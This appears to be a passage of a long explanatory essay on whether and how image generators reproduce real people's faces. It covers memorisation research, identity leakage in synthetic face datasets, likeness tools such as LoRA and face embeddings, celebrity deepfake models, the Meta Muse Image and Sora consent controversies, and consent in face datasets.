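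The sculptor's portrait would be an exception to the claim that making realistic people requires images of real people, unless "image" includes whatever she remembers. That definition would make the claim true but nearly trivial, because it would mean only that nobody can depict people without knowing what they look like. Accepting the exception is better, although her knowledge still came from real people.

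She would be a poor substitute for a generator, though, because she might spend months on one face. To train a generator on her work, a developer would need her to sculpt thousands of different people, with the right mixture of ages, noses and teeth. The generator would then learn her idea of what people look like, and would miss anything she had failed to notice.

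## How much of any one real person remains in a generated face?

A generator trained on photographs of people could reproduce a real person's face, whereas one trained on a sculptor's invented faces would do so only by chance. A generator has memorised a photograph if it can produce a copy or near-copy of that photograph. It has generalised if it produces new faces that follow the same patterns as the training data. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that generalising requires both novelty (the pictures aren't copies) and fidelity (they resemble real ones). Random noise, for example, is novel but doesn't resemble a real picture, so a generator that produces it hasn't generalised.

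FID does not distinguish new images from copies of the training pictures. Marion and Wu trained diffusion models on small pictures of animals and vehicles. They got almost the same FID whether they compared the output with the training pictures or with pictures held back from training, even as the models went from making new images to making copies. The FID scores of face generators therefore don't show how much of any one person is in the output.

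### Near-copies of photographs

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues showed that an early version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had memorised some of its 160 million training images. They looked for copies of the 350,000 images that occurred most often in the training data and found over a hundred near-copies, 58% of which were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject.

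That is roughly one in 3,000 of the images they tried, and they had chosen the images most likely to be copied. Most of the copied images occurred at least 100 times in the training data. A model trains on such an image at least 100 times as often as on one that occurs once, so it is much more likely to copy a publicity portrait that hundreds of websites have reprinted than a holiday snapshot.

Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, had memorised more. The researchers found copies of 23 of its 1,000 most repeated images. This rate isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's, because those 1,000 images were a more extreme selection than the 350,000. But they also tried images unlike the rest of the training data, and recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. Each of the three occurred only once in Imagen's training data. The researchers attribute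 the difference to Imagen's greater size, smaller training set and longer training.

The researchers counted only near-copies of whole pictures, so they would not have counted a generated image of the same woman in a new pose.

### Two models with no photographs in common

If a generated face depended on particular photographs, a model trained on other photographs should produce a different face. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), using CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits. They trained two diffusion models on sets of portraits with no photograph in common, then had both models generate faces from the same noise.

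When each training set had up to 100 photographs, each model reproduced photographs from its own set, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000, the output resembled a training photograph but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the photographs in either set. No photograph was in both sets, so no single photograph can have been necessary for a face that both models produced.

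The two models still produced different faces from some starting noise. The pictures were only 80 pixels square, and larger ones required more training photographs, though not in proportion to their size. The researchers had also removed near-duplicates before training, the kind of picture that Stable Diffusion had memorised.

More seriously, the two sets probably had people in common. CelebA covers 10,177 celebrities, 82% of whom appear at least ten times. Unless the researchers kept each celebrity's photographs in the same set, most of these people would have been in both. So although the experiment is strong evidence that a model can do without any one photograph, it is much weaker evidence that the model would work as well without all of one person's photographs.

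### Removing one person altogether

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, removed all of a person's photographs at once. Retraining a generator without each celebrity in turn would have taken thousands of runs, so they built one from which they could remove a person after training. It averages the noise estimates of 22 diffusion models, each trained on about half the data. Each celebrity's photographs go to a different combination of models. To remove someone, Dai and Gifford switch off every model trained on that person's photographs and generate the face again from the same noise. Everyone else's photographs are still in the training data of at least one remaining model. If each person's photographs go to 11 of the 22 models, there are 705,432 possible combinations, more than enough for the 8,192 celebrities in their largest experiments with faces.

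Researchers tested 23 generators that made faces, handwritten digits, clothes, paintings and other pictures. For each generated picture, they recorded the largest change that removing any one source from the training data could cause. That change shrank as the training sets grew. They show one generated face for which no such removal makes a visible difference.

They also found that how closely a training picture resembles the output is a poor guide to how much it influenced the output. When the training set was small, removing the picture that looked most like the output tended to change the output a lot, but when the set was large, removing that picture often had no more effect than removing some other one. If the retired teacher who sees herself in the pharmacy leaflet found her photograph in the training data, that would not show that the woman in the leaflet came from it, because thousands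 of other portraits could have supplied the same nose and smile.

A later version of the work appeared in *Nature Communications*, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author*. The trade blog Kaptur's account of it, *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, reports that influence also faded in models that follow text prompts. Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 models on handwritten digits to confirm that switching off components gives the same result as retraining.

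The method removes one source at a time, so it can't show what would happen if a whole group were removed, such as all the women over sixty in reading glasses. It also works only on a generator built for the purpose, which commercial generators are not.

### When memorisation sets in

A diffusion model that perfectly met its training objective would copy its training images, so researchers have had to explain why large generators mostly make new pictures. The main explanation from the past two years is that developers stop training long before the model reaches that point.

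Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA portraits, shrunk to 32 pixels square and turned grey. They counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training photograph was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. In their main model, the faces became good after about 100,000 training steps, however many portraits there were. Memorised faces began to appear after about 300 steps per portrait:

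- with 1,000 portraits, after about 300,000 steps
- with 10,000 portraits, after about 3 million steps

A developer can get good faces that aren't copies by stopping training after the faces become good but before copying starts. By the same calculation, a model trained on about 330 portraits has no such interval, because it starts copying as soon as its faces become good.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that models trained on larger sets of photographs memorised later, even when the models had all processed each photograph the same number of times. The delay therefore isn't only due to each photograph being processed less often in a larger set.

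Larger models learned to make good faces sooner and also began to memorise sooner. Marion and Wu also found that larger models memorise sooner. They consider the question of why large generators don't memorise largely resolved, because in most practical cases memorisation would take longer than any feasible training run. This conclusion is partly extrapolation, since they had trouble finding even one affordable experiment in which a model first made reasonable pictures and later memorised its training images.

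Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measure how much a generated picture reveals about which training set its model learned from. A single picture identifies the set if the model has memorised it, but reveals very little if the model has generalised, because models trained on different sets then produce much the same pictures. The researchers trained models on between 10 and 100,000 photographs of many subjects, and repeated the analysis on other collections, including the FFHQ portraits.

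The change from memorising to generalising was gradual, taking place over more than a tenfold range of training-set sizes. Beyond that range, ten times as many pictures left about a tenth of the trace of the training set, apart from a small remainder from randomness in training and measurement. Larger models needed more pictures before the change began. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar delay for larger models trained on pictures of everyday objects and churches. A company that enlarges its model but not its training data therefore moves back towards memorisation.

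All these measurements are averages. A generator can have a very low average and still reproduce a few people closely, as Stable Diffusion did.

### Generated people who match real ones

Identity leakage matters most in the generated datasets that developers of face recognition software use in place of real photographs. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, examined six of these datasets. They used face embeddings to compare every generated image with every photograph in the generator's training data, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset. In all six, they found generated faces that several observers unanimously matched to a person in the training data. This included DCFace, even though its developers had already deleted images that were too similar to the training photographs.

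The study shows that leakage happens, but not how often. The researchers set aside many high-scoring pairs because the images showed no face, two people who didn't look alike, or children, who are hard for both software and people to tell apart. They warn that similarity scores alone can't provide a reliable count.

Relying on observers is also a problem because people are bad at matching strangers' faces. Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces*, showed 66 people pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered "same" for 50.7% of pairs in which StyleGAN had made one face by blending the other with three more real faces, 50.3% of pairs that showed one real person and 52.2% of pairs that showed two. They were guessing throughout, so their answers don't show that the blends hid anyone's identity.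 The teacher's children would be much better judges of whether the woman in the leaflet looks like her.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested the usual automatic method, which reports a leak when a generated face is similar enough to its closest real photograph to pass as the same person. They used it to compare nine generated datasets with real ones, including some that the generators had never used. On average across five recognition programs, the method reported at least 99.9% of the faces in every generated dataset as leaks from CASIA-WebFace, although several of the generators had no connection with it. They call these apparent leaks from unused data "phantom leakage".

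Chance matches explain much of the apparent leakage. The test's threshold allows recognition software to mistake one in 1,000 pairs of different people for the same person. At that rate, an entirely new face would match about 494 of CASIA-WebFace's 494,000 photographs. Some matches may be genuine, because datasets collected from the web tend to include the same people, as *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) notes. But the results also varied widely with the software used. When the HyperFace dataset was compared with CelebA, one program found leakage in 0.3% of faces and another in 97.4%.

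### Scaled Overlap

Two strangers can look alike, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues ask whether generated people are closer to real people than real people are to one another. Their measure, Scaled Overlap, is:

SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx, for x from −1 to 1

Here *x* is a face's similarity to its closest match, averaged over the five programs. *f_S(x)* describes how common each similarity is among generated faces matched to real ones. *F_R(x)* is the share of real faces whose similarity to their closest match among *other* real people is below *x*. For example, if a generated face has a similarity of 0.6 to its closest real match, and 80% of real faces have a closest match below 0.6, the generated face scores 80. SO is the average score over all generated faces.

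SO is 50 when generated faces are exactly as close to real people as real people are to one another. A higher score is evidence of leakage in the dataset as a whole. The researchers calculate SO for single images and for identities, where they average the embeddings of all the images of each person. The table gives scores for some generated datasets against real datasets used to make them.

| Generated dataset | Compared with | SO, identities | SO, single images |
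|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 93.3 | 53.7 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| DCFace | WebFace4M | 45.3 | 27.5 |
| CemiFace | CASIA-WebFace | 44.4 | 19.3 |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | 38.8 | 21.3 |
| HyperFace | FFHQ | 15.5 | 10.4 |

Only three datasets exceed 50 for identities, and in two of them, SFace2 and IDNet, single images are well below 50. Averaging many images of one person removes much of the effect of pose and lighting, so the average can show a clear resemblance even if no single image looks like a copy.

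A score below 50 doesn't clear a dataset, because SO is an average. The researchers mixed real photographs into HyperFace and found that the score rose in a straight line with the share of real ones:

SO(p) = (1 − p) × SO_synth + p × SO_leak

Here *p* is the share of leaked images, *SO_leak* is their score, and *SO_synth* is the score of the rest. Suppose a dataset would score 15 without leaks, but 10% of its images are leaks that score 100. It then scores 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 100 = 23.5, which looks harmless even though one image in ten reproduces a real person. The score would pass 50 only if more than about 41% of the images were leaks.

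The measure can therefore settle some disputes but not all. *Beyond Real Faces* had named IDNet and IDiff-Face as the two datasets with the most apparent leakage. The new scores support that for IDNet. IDiff-Face's score of 38.8 is consistent with no leakage, but also with the striking individual matches that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found in the dataset.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also looked at the ten real photographs closest to each generated face, which most often showed six to eight different people. In most datasets, a single person dominated the ten for fewer than 5% of generated faces, though the share reached 6.6% for SFace2. The researchers conclude that most generated faces draw on several people. The result shows that most generated faces lie near several real people, but given Dai and Gifford's experiments, we can't assume that those people's photographs produced the face.

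### Why conditioning can leak more than training

CemiFace's generator was trained on photographs from CASIA-WebFace and was given identities from WebFace4M to draw, which is called conditioning. CemiFace scores 44.4 against CASIA-WebFace and 93.3 against WebFace4M, so in this case conditioning left a much stronger trace of real people than training did.

During training, each photograph contributes small corrections to the model, which are combined with those from hundreds of thousands of other photographs. When a generator is conditioned on a chosen identity, it is meant to keep that identity consistent from one picture to the next. If the identity comes from a real person, a generator that works well will produce faces that look like them.

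Part of CemiFace's score comes from the fact that five of the 55 images for each supposedly artificial person were copies of a real photograph. Without those five, the identity score was still 89, so the generated images also resemble the real person. The score for single images fell to 49, about what one would expect of different real people.

SFace2 and IDNet combine the two routes. Their developers labelled each training photograph with the identity of the person in it and trained the generator to produce a face for a given label. The model therefore had a separate input for every real person in the set, so training pushed it to learn what distinguished each of them.

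Developers can choose identities that don't belong to anyone and delete generated faces that too closely resemble a real one, but filtering has had mixed results. *Beyond Real Faces* says that the developers of another dataset, Vec2Face, reported that only 0.4% of their samples overlapped with real people and discarded those samples. Another research group still reported that the method leaks identities.

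### Tracing a face to a photograph

Removing one person's photograph from a large training set usually makes little difference to the model, but models can reproduce the faces of a minority of people. Those most at risk have pictures that appear many times in the training data, belong to a small training set, or have identities that developers use to condition the model. It is much harder to find out whether a particular photograph influenced a particular generated face.

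Researchers call this problem data attribution. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, define influential images as those without which the model could no longer generate the picture. Testing every possible set of images by retraining is out of the question, so they start from a method that reverses the problem. It adjusts the model to forget the generated picture, then checks which training pictures the model has got worse at:

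τ(ẑ, z) = L(z, θ₋ẑ) − L(z, θ₀)

Here *ẑ* is the generated picture and *z* is a training picture, each with its caption. *L* is the model's error on the training picture, *θ₀* are the model's original settings, and *θ₋ẑ* are its settings after forgetting *ẑ*. If the error on a photograph rises from 0.10 to 0.13, the photograph's influence score is 0.03.

This method takes about two hours per generated picture with 100,000 training images. Wang and colleagues used its results to train a fast search that takes about 19 milliseconds. They tested both on a model trained on everyday scenes by deleting the highest-ranked images and retraining. When they deleted 500 images chosen by the slow method, the error on the generated picture rose 1.7 times as much as when they deleted 500 at random. With 4,000 images, it rose three times as much. Images beyond the first 500 evidently still mattered, so the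 influence on a picture was spread over many images.

The fast search only ranks images, so it could put the teacher's photograph first without showing whether that photograph contributed a tenth of the face or a millionth. Wang and colleagues also applied it to Stable Diffusion, but retraining that model to check the results was impractical. Instead, they tested how well the fast search agreed with the slow method, and only on the 100,000 most likely candidates out of about 400 million images. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues report a more accurate method in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026), but say that existing methods are still too unreliable for real-world use.

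Most of these methods need both the model and its training data. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares small patches of the generated picture with patches of the training pictures, so it doesn't need the model, but it still needs the training pictures. Scaled Overlap needs them too. Borsukiewicz and colleagues write that if a company doesn't disclose what it trained on, investigators must first work out whether it used a given dataset. The teacher could show that the woman in the leaflet looks like her, but she couldn't show whether the generator had learned from her photograph.

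## What does it take to generate a particular real person?

Generating a portrait of the pharmacist requires information about her specifically, whereas it is hard to tell whose photographs shaped the invented woman in the leaflet. The stronger claim of dependence therefore holds for likenesses, and the main question is how much information about the person is needed to generate one.

### From hundreds of pictures to one

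For a famous person, the information is usually in the training data already. A film star may appear in thousands of photographs captioned with her name, so her name works in a request much as the words "in profile" do. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared how often celebrities appeared in the training data with how closely generated pictures resembled them. The resemblance rose sharply once a celebrity appeared in a few hundred pictures. The training data probably contains far fewer pictures of the pharmacist, and if she shares a name with a celebrity such as Emma Watson, requests using that name will produce the celebrity.

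A user can also continue training a finished generator on photographs of one subject. *DreamBooth* (2022), by Ruiz and colleagues at Google, made this practical with three to five pictures. The method ties the subject to a new name, which the user can then include in any request. Most of the paper's test subjects were pets and objects such as backpacks, but the method also works for people.

With so few pictures, a generator that learns one particular dog can start turning every dog into that one. Ruiz and colleagues therefore also trained it on pictures of ordinary dogs that it had made beforehand, and minimised the sum of two errors:

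L = L_subject + λ L_class

*L_subject* is the error on the new photographs, *L_class* is the error on the ordinary pictures, and *λ* sets the weight of *L_class*. The generator still needs what it learned from other subjects, because five snapshots of a dog on a sofa don't show what the dog would look like in snow.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this kind of training much cheaper. It leaves the generator's original settings alone and learns a small correction to them:

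W′ = W + BA

Here *W* is a grid of the original settings, and *B* and *A* are two thin grids whose product has the same size as *W*. If *W* were 1,000 by 1,000, it would hold a million numbers. With *B* at 1,000 by 10 and *A* at 10 by 1,000, training would adjust only 20,000. The correction is stored in a small, separate file, so one person can make it and thousands can download it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) that some of the most popular such files were listed as using about 200 photographs of the person depicted, but many were listed as using as few as 20.

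A face embedding reduces the requirement to one photograph, with no further training. Recognition software usually compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of the numbers in each list. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had three. If two photographs of the pharmacist gave (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), their similarity would be 0.96. If a stranger's photograph gave (0, 0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the first photograph would be only 0.48.

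To train a diffusion model to draw from embeddings, developers compute one for each training photograph and give it to the model as an extra input, much like a caption. After training on photographs of enough other people, the model can produce a face from an embedding it has never received, including the pharmacist's. Arc2Face, which made the people in Digi2Real look more realistic, works this way. One photograph leaves out many details, such as the other side of her face or the teeth behind closed lips, and the model fills these in with whatever is common among similar faces.

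### What a single upload can do

Consumer products now let users generate images and videos of themselves by uploading a photograph. Google Vids, a video editor, builds a talking avatar of its user from one selfie and a short voice recording, according to Android Authority's *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) suggests combining a selfie with a holiday photograph to make a postcard. The large models behind such products can often take the photograph itself as input along with the written request, and companies rarely explain whether their products also compute a face embedding.

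The best test of a single photograph so far is the celebrity experiment by Kramer and colleagues. Viewers accepted many pictures that GPT-4o had made from one unnamed photograph. But GPT-4o had probably trained on other pictures of the same celebrities, so the experiment may overstate how well a model could depict the pharmacist from one photograph.

The drop from hundreds of photographs to one puts people who aren't famous at much greater risk. The face-swapping programs that spread online in 2017 worked best with at least hundreds of pictures of the target, so users mostly picked actresses, whose films provided hours of footage. Someone with four photographs online was fairly safe. Now a single portrait on an employer's staff page would be enough. Removing it would help only a little, since friends post group photographs and a classmate or colleague can take a new picture.

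Some products still have safeguards. Google limits the avatars in Vids to the account holder's own likeness, and many companies filter requests for sexual pictures. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such filters offer little protection against misuse of open models, which users can download and run on their own computers without restrictions.

### Doubles and descriptions

A likeness doesn't strictly require an image of the person. The designer could photograph the pharmacist's double, and her customers might never know, but the designer would have to know what the pharmacist looks like to choose the double. The retired teacher who recognises herself in the leaflet is a better exception. If the resemblance is pure chance, the generator produced her likeness with no information about her. But anyone who wanted a chance likeness of a chosen person would need to know that person's face to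 recognise it when it appeared.

A verbal description can identify a person without specifying her face. In principle, about 33 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among eight billion, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. But a date of birth and a street address can also single her out, and they contain no information about her face. Words for faces are also vague. Thousands of women have "a round face, grey hair and a slightly crooked nose", but they look different enough for their children to tell them apart.

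Some police software partly gets around this by showing a witness a screen of generated faces, letting them pick the closest, and producing new ones based on that choice. Each choice adds information that the witness couldn't have put into words. The resulting faces are often poor likenesses, but better generators may improve them. If they do, this method would be an exception to the need for an *image* of the person, though it would still need information about her from somebody who remembered her face.

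### Who gets copied

To measure how widely people were already using these methods on others, Hawkins and colleagues counted the models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. By the end of December 2024, there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads in total, or about 430 each on average. Four in five used LoRA. Nearly 2,400 of the models had appeared in December alone.

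Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded at least one such model. About half of them had uploaded exactly one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Money seems to have mattered little to the makers, since tips for all the models came to roughly $1,500.

The researchers hand-labelled popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing models of all kinds. They found 2,083 variants made to depict identifiable people, of which 2,008 (96.4%) depicted women. On Civitai, the models of women accounted for 98.4% of downloads. Among the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 46 depicted people in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in sexual films, and 13 internet personalities.

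The label "celebrity" was applied loosely. More than a thousand of the models had an Instagram tag, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. None of the model descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the subject's consent.

These figures show how many tools existed, not how many pictures people made or how many of those were sexual. The researchers generated no images, on ethical grounds, and judged the makers' intentions from tags and descriptions. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had "nude". But Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people while allowing models that could produce them, so makers had a reason to be discreet. The count also left out models exchanged privately. Civitai announced a ban on models of real people in May 2025, after the period the study covered, but the ban doesn't remove copies people had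 already downloaded.

Surveys about sexual deepfakes also suggest that the people depicted are often classmates rather than film stars. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced such an image in some way. These percentages don't count victims, because one picture can reach a whole school. Hawkins and colleagues also cite an estimate that 99% of sexual deepfakes depict women and girls.

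In a lawsuit filed in Arizona in January 2026, three women allege that a group of men took photographs from the women's Instagram accounts and used AI to make pornographic pictures and videos of them. According to AI Law Wiki, the women also accuse the men of selling a course, for $24.95 a month, that included advice on choosing whom to copy.

Mainstream products have had the same problem. NBC News reported that Apple threatened to remove Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. The report is listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images.

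### Three days of Muse Image

On July 7, 2026, Meta released Muse Image, the first image generator from its Meta Superintelligence Labs division. Users could mention any adult's public Instagram account in a request and get pictures of that person. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) reported the next day that the setting allowing this was on by default. According to Fox 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026), a Meta spokesperson told the *New York Times* that private accounts and those of users under 18 were exempt.

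The feature exposed ordinary people to a problem famous people already had, because anyone could now request pictures of them by name. A public account is also an unusually good source, because it often holds many pictures of its owner in one place. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify people when somebody used their likeness. They could opt out, but that would not remove pictures already made, according to Public Citizen's *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy*.

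Objections came quickly from people who don't usually campaign together. On July 8, the talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent" for any use of a person's likeness (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). The next day, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. The actor Hannah Einbinder told her followers to turn the setting off, and in Australia the independent MP Allegra Spender did so herself, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026). J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, complained that people's faces had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment".

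Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people. Those protections covered what the pictures might show, but most critics objected to the lack of permission. A flattering portrait of the pharmacist on a beach would have passed Meta's filters and still used her face without asking her. Alexandr Wang, who runs the division, told Axios that the company was "being thoughtful" about what to do next.

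On the afternoon of July 10, Meta announced that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available, and gave no date for its return. SAG-AFTRA called the withdrawal "the responsible thing to do", according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Muse Image still makes pictures from photographs that users supply. The withdrawal removed a shortcut, but anyone can still save a picture from a public account and upload it to a generator that accepts it.

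### Likenesses by invitation

OpenAI had started from the opposite default. Its Sora video app refused photographs with people in them when it launched in September 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported. To appear in a video, users had to create a "cameo" by following instructions to verify their identity, and they could then let friends use it. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that users could withdraw permission at any time and see every video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts.

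This arrangement protected living people who had an account, but people who have died can't record a cameo. OpenAI temporarily blocked Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness after users made what it called "disrespectful depictions" of him, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*.

OpenAI also loosened its rule for living people. By March 2026, Sora accepted photographs of family and friends if the user declared that the people in them had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI put stricter limits on videos made from these photographs than on cameos, which it had renamed "characters". Unlike a cameo, though, such a video did not require the person shown to take part.

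OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026. It wanted to save computing power and narrow its focus, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), so the closure is little evidence about whether opt-in likenesses can work. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI said that the service that let other software use Sora would end on September 24, and promised to delete users' data after any final export period.

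Google now offers the closest equivalent. Adults can record their face and voice to create an avatar in its Gemini app, though not in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, according to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*. At first, only the person depicted could use the avatar. Since late October 2026, users have been able to share their avatars with friends, who can tag the avatars in requests, according to Priyadarshini's *Google makes Gemini’s AI avatars social* (2026). For the person typing the request, this is much like the feature Meta withdrew.

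| Feature | What the person depicted had to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Image, Instagram mentions | Nothing, unless they wanted to opt out | Withdrawn July 10, 2026 |
| Sora cameos, later "characters" | Record themselves and choose who could use the result | Closed April 26, 2026 |
| Sora, uploaded photographs | Nothing, but the uploader had to declare their consent | Closed April 26, 2026 |
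| Gemini avatars | Record themselves and choose whom to share with | Available in some countries |

An opt-in feature protects people only if there is no easier way to get the same picture. When Google introduced avatars to Gemini, it described them as "completely optional" and told users they could keep uploading their own photos instead.

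## Where do the photographs come from, and did the people in them agree?

Someone who records a Gemini avatar agrees to let Google generate her face. But image generators are also trained on photographs of far more people, and the makers of the best-known photo collections asked almost none of them for permission.

### From celebrity portraits to the whole web

| Collection | Size | Source | What became of it |
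|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (2014) | 202,599 images of 10,177 people | CelebFaces, an earlier collection | Researchers still use it |
| MS-Celeb-1M (2016) | About 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people | Web searches | Microsoft withdrew it in 2019, but copies circulate |
| FFHQ (2018) | 70,000 faces from 67,646 photographs | Flickr | NVIDIA distributes it |
| LAION-5B (2022) | 5.8 billion links with captions | Common Crawl, an archive of the web | LAION withdrew it in December 2023 and issued a version with 5.5 billion links in August 2024 |
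| DataComp CommonPool (2023) | 12.8 billion links with captions | Common Crawl | Still available when researchers audited it in 2025 |

Early collectors concentrated on famous people, presumably because searching for a well-known name turns up many pictures of the same face. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits for software that recognises facial features. Each portrait has 40 labels, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018). Developers later used the same portraits to train image generators, a use that barely existed when the collectors chose them.

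Microsoft used the word "celebrity" loosely in its collection of face images. Harvey (2021), in *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)*, found 69,219 images of 798 people whose biographies mention that they are journalists. Microsoft also published 900,000 names without pictures so that other researchers could gather the faces. The list included Shoshana Zuboff, a prominent critic of surveillance by technology companies. The collection was meant for face recognition, but recognition software computes the face embeddings that many generators use to depict a particular person.

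Microsoft closed the MS-Celeb-1M website in 2019, after an investigation by the *Financial Times*. Microsoft said the site "was intended for academic purposes", according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*. By June the files were back on a file-sharing network, and in November Microsoft's own researchers used them in a new paper. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study showing that researchers used MS-Celeb-1M and two other collections hundreds of times in published work after they were withdrawn.

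LAION-5B and CommonPool contain links and captions instead of pictures. Anyone who wants the pictures runs a program that downloads them from the original websites. The collections are too large for anyone to look at every picture, so for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random thousandth of CommonPool and searched it for personal information. They found credit cards, passports and birth certificates, and estimate that the whole collection includes at least 136,000 CVs of people whose existence can be confirmed online.

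Two face detectors found faces in 19% and 25% of a smaller sample of CommonPool. At those rates, the full dataset would contain roughly 2.4 to 3.2 billion pictures with faces, although detectors sometimes mistake a drawing for a person.

### What companies disclose

Companies often don't disclose their training data, so Hong and colleagues couldn't tell whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool. The developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen have all acknowledged using parts of LAION-5B. Google's acknowledgment concerned the first version of Imagen, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), so it is little evidence of what Google's current models were trained on.

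Some developers publish overall figures about their training pictures. Alibaba has disclosed what share of Qwen-Image's show people, which is more than most companies disclose, but the pharmacist can't tell from that figure whether she is in any of them.

Critics can examine only published collections, which gives companies a reason to publish less. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could encourage secrecy, but point out that developers were already secretive.

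### One photograph and six parties

Suppose that in 2007 the retired teacher went to a friend's wedding, and a photograph of her there ended up in a face collection. Hong and colleagues distinguish the people and organisations it would pass through:

1. **The subject.** The teacher smiled at the camera. At most, she agreed to appear in her friend's wedding pictures.
2. **The photographer.** He took the picture, so he usually owns the copyright and can license it to others without asking her.
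3. **The uploader.** His studio put the picture on Flickr to advertise its work, under a Creative Commons licence, a standard form that lets strangers reuse a picture on certain conditions.
4. **The platform.** Flickr hosted the picture and set the terms on which automated programs could collect it.
5. **The dataset maker.** Eleven years later, a program found the picture, confirmed the licence and cropped out her face.
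6. **The model developer.** A company downloaded the collection and trained a generator on it.

Everyone after the teacher could cite permission from somebody earlier in the chain, but none of that permission came from her. The licence covers the photographer's copyright, but he couldn't consent on her behalf to the use of her face.

The sample record in NVIDIA's *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)* dataset describes a photograph that somebody uploaded in August 2007 and NVIDIA's program collected in October 2018. GANs appeared in 2014, so the uploader can't have had them in mind.

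NVIDIA accepted only pictures whose licences allowed free reuse, at least for non-commercial purposes. *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) notes, in its list of the data behind its models, that NVIDIA did not contact the pictures' owners. The filmmaker Brett Gaylor was surprised to find his honeymoon photographs in two face collections, as Harvey recounts in *Creative Commons Biometrics*.

LAION relied on a weaker kind of permission. The datasheet for *LAION-5B* treats a website as consenting if its operator hasn't told automated programs to stay away, which is at best the platform's agreement. The datasheet also states that nobody notified the people concerned, and that those shown in an image "might not have given their consent to its upload".

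The teacher may have been happy for wedding guests to see her picture and still object to a company using it to build a product. The defence that the pictures were already public therefore does not show that she agreed to this use. Hong and colleagues draw here on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that privacy depends on whether information is passed on in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. On that view, passing on a picture can violate someone's privacy even if the picture was already public.

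### Children and other people in the shot

Some people in these collections weren't the intended subject of a photograph. NVIDIA sometimes cropped several faces from one picture, so its 70,000 faces came from 67,646 photographs. If another guest was standing beside the teacher, that guest's face could have become a separate training image.

Many of the faces belong to children. *FFHQ Dataset* (Harvey, 2023) gives age estimates from a later version of the collection. By these estimates, 12,581 of 69,471 faces (18%) fall into the age groups under 18, and more than half of those are in the youngest group, up to age six.

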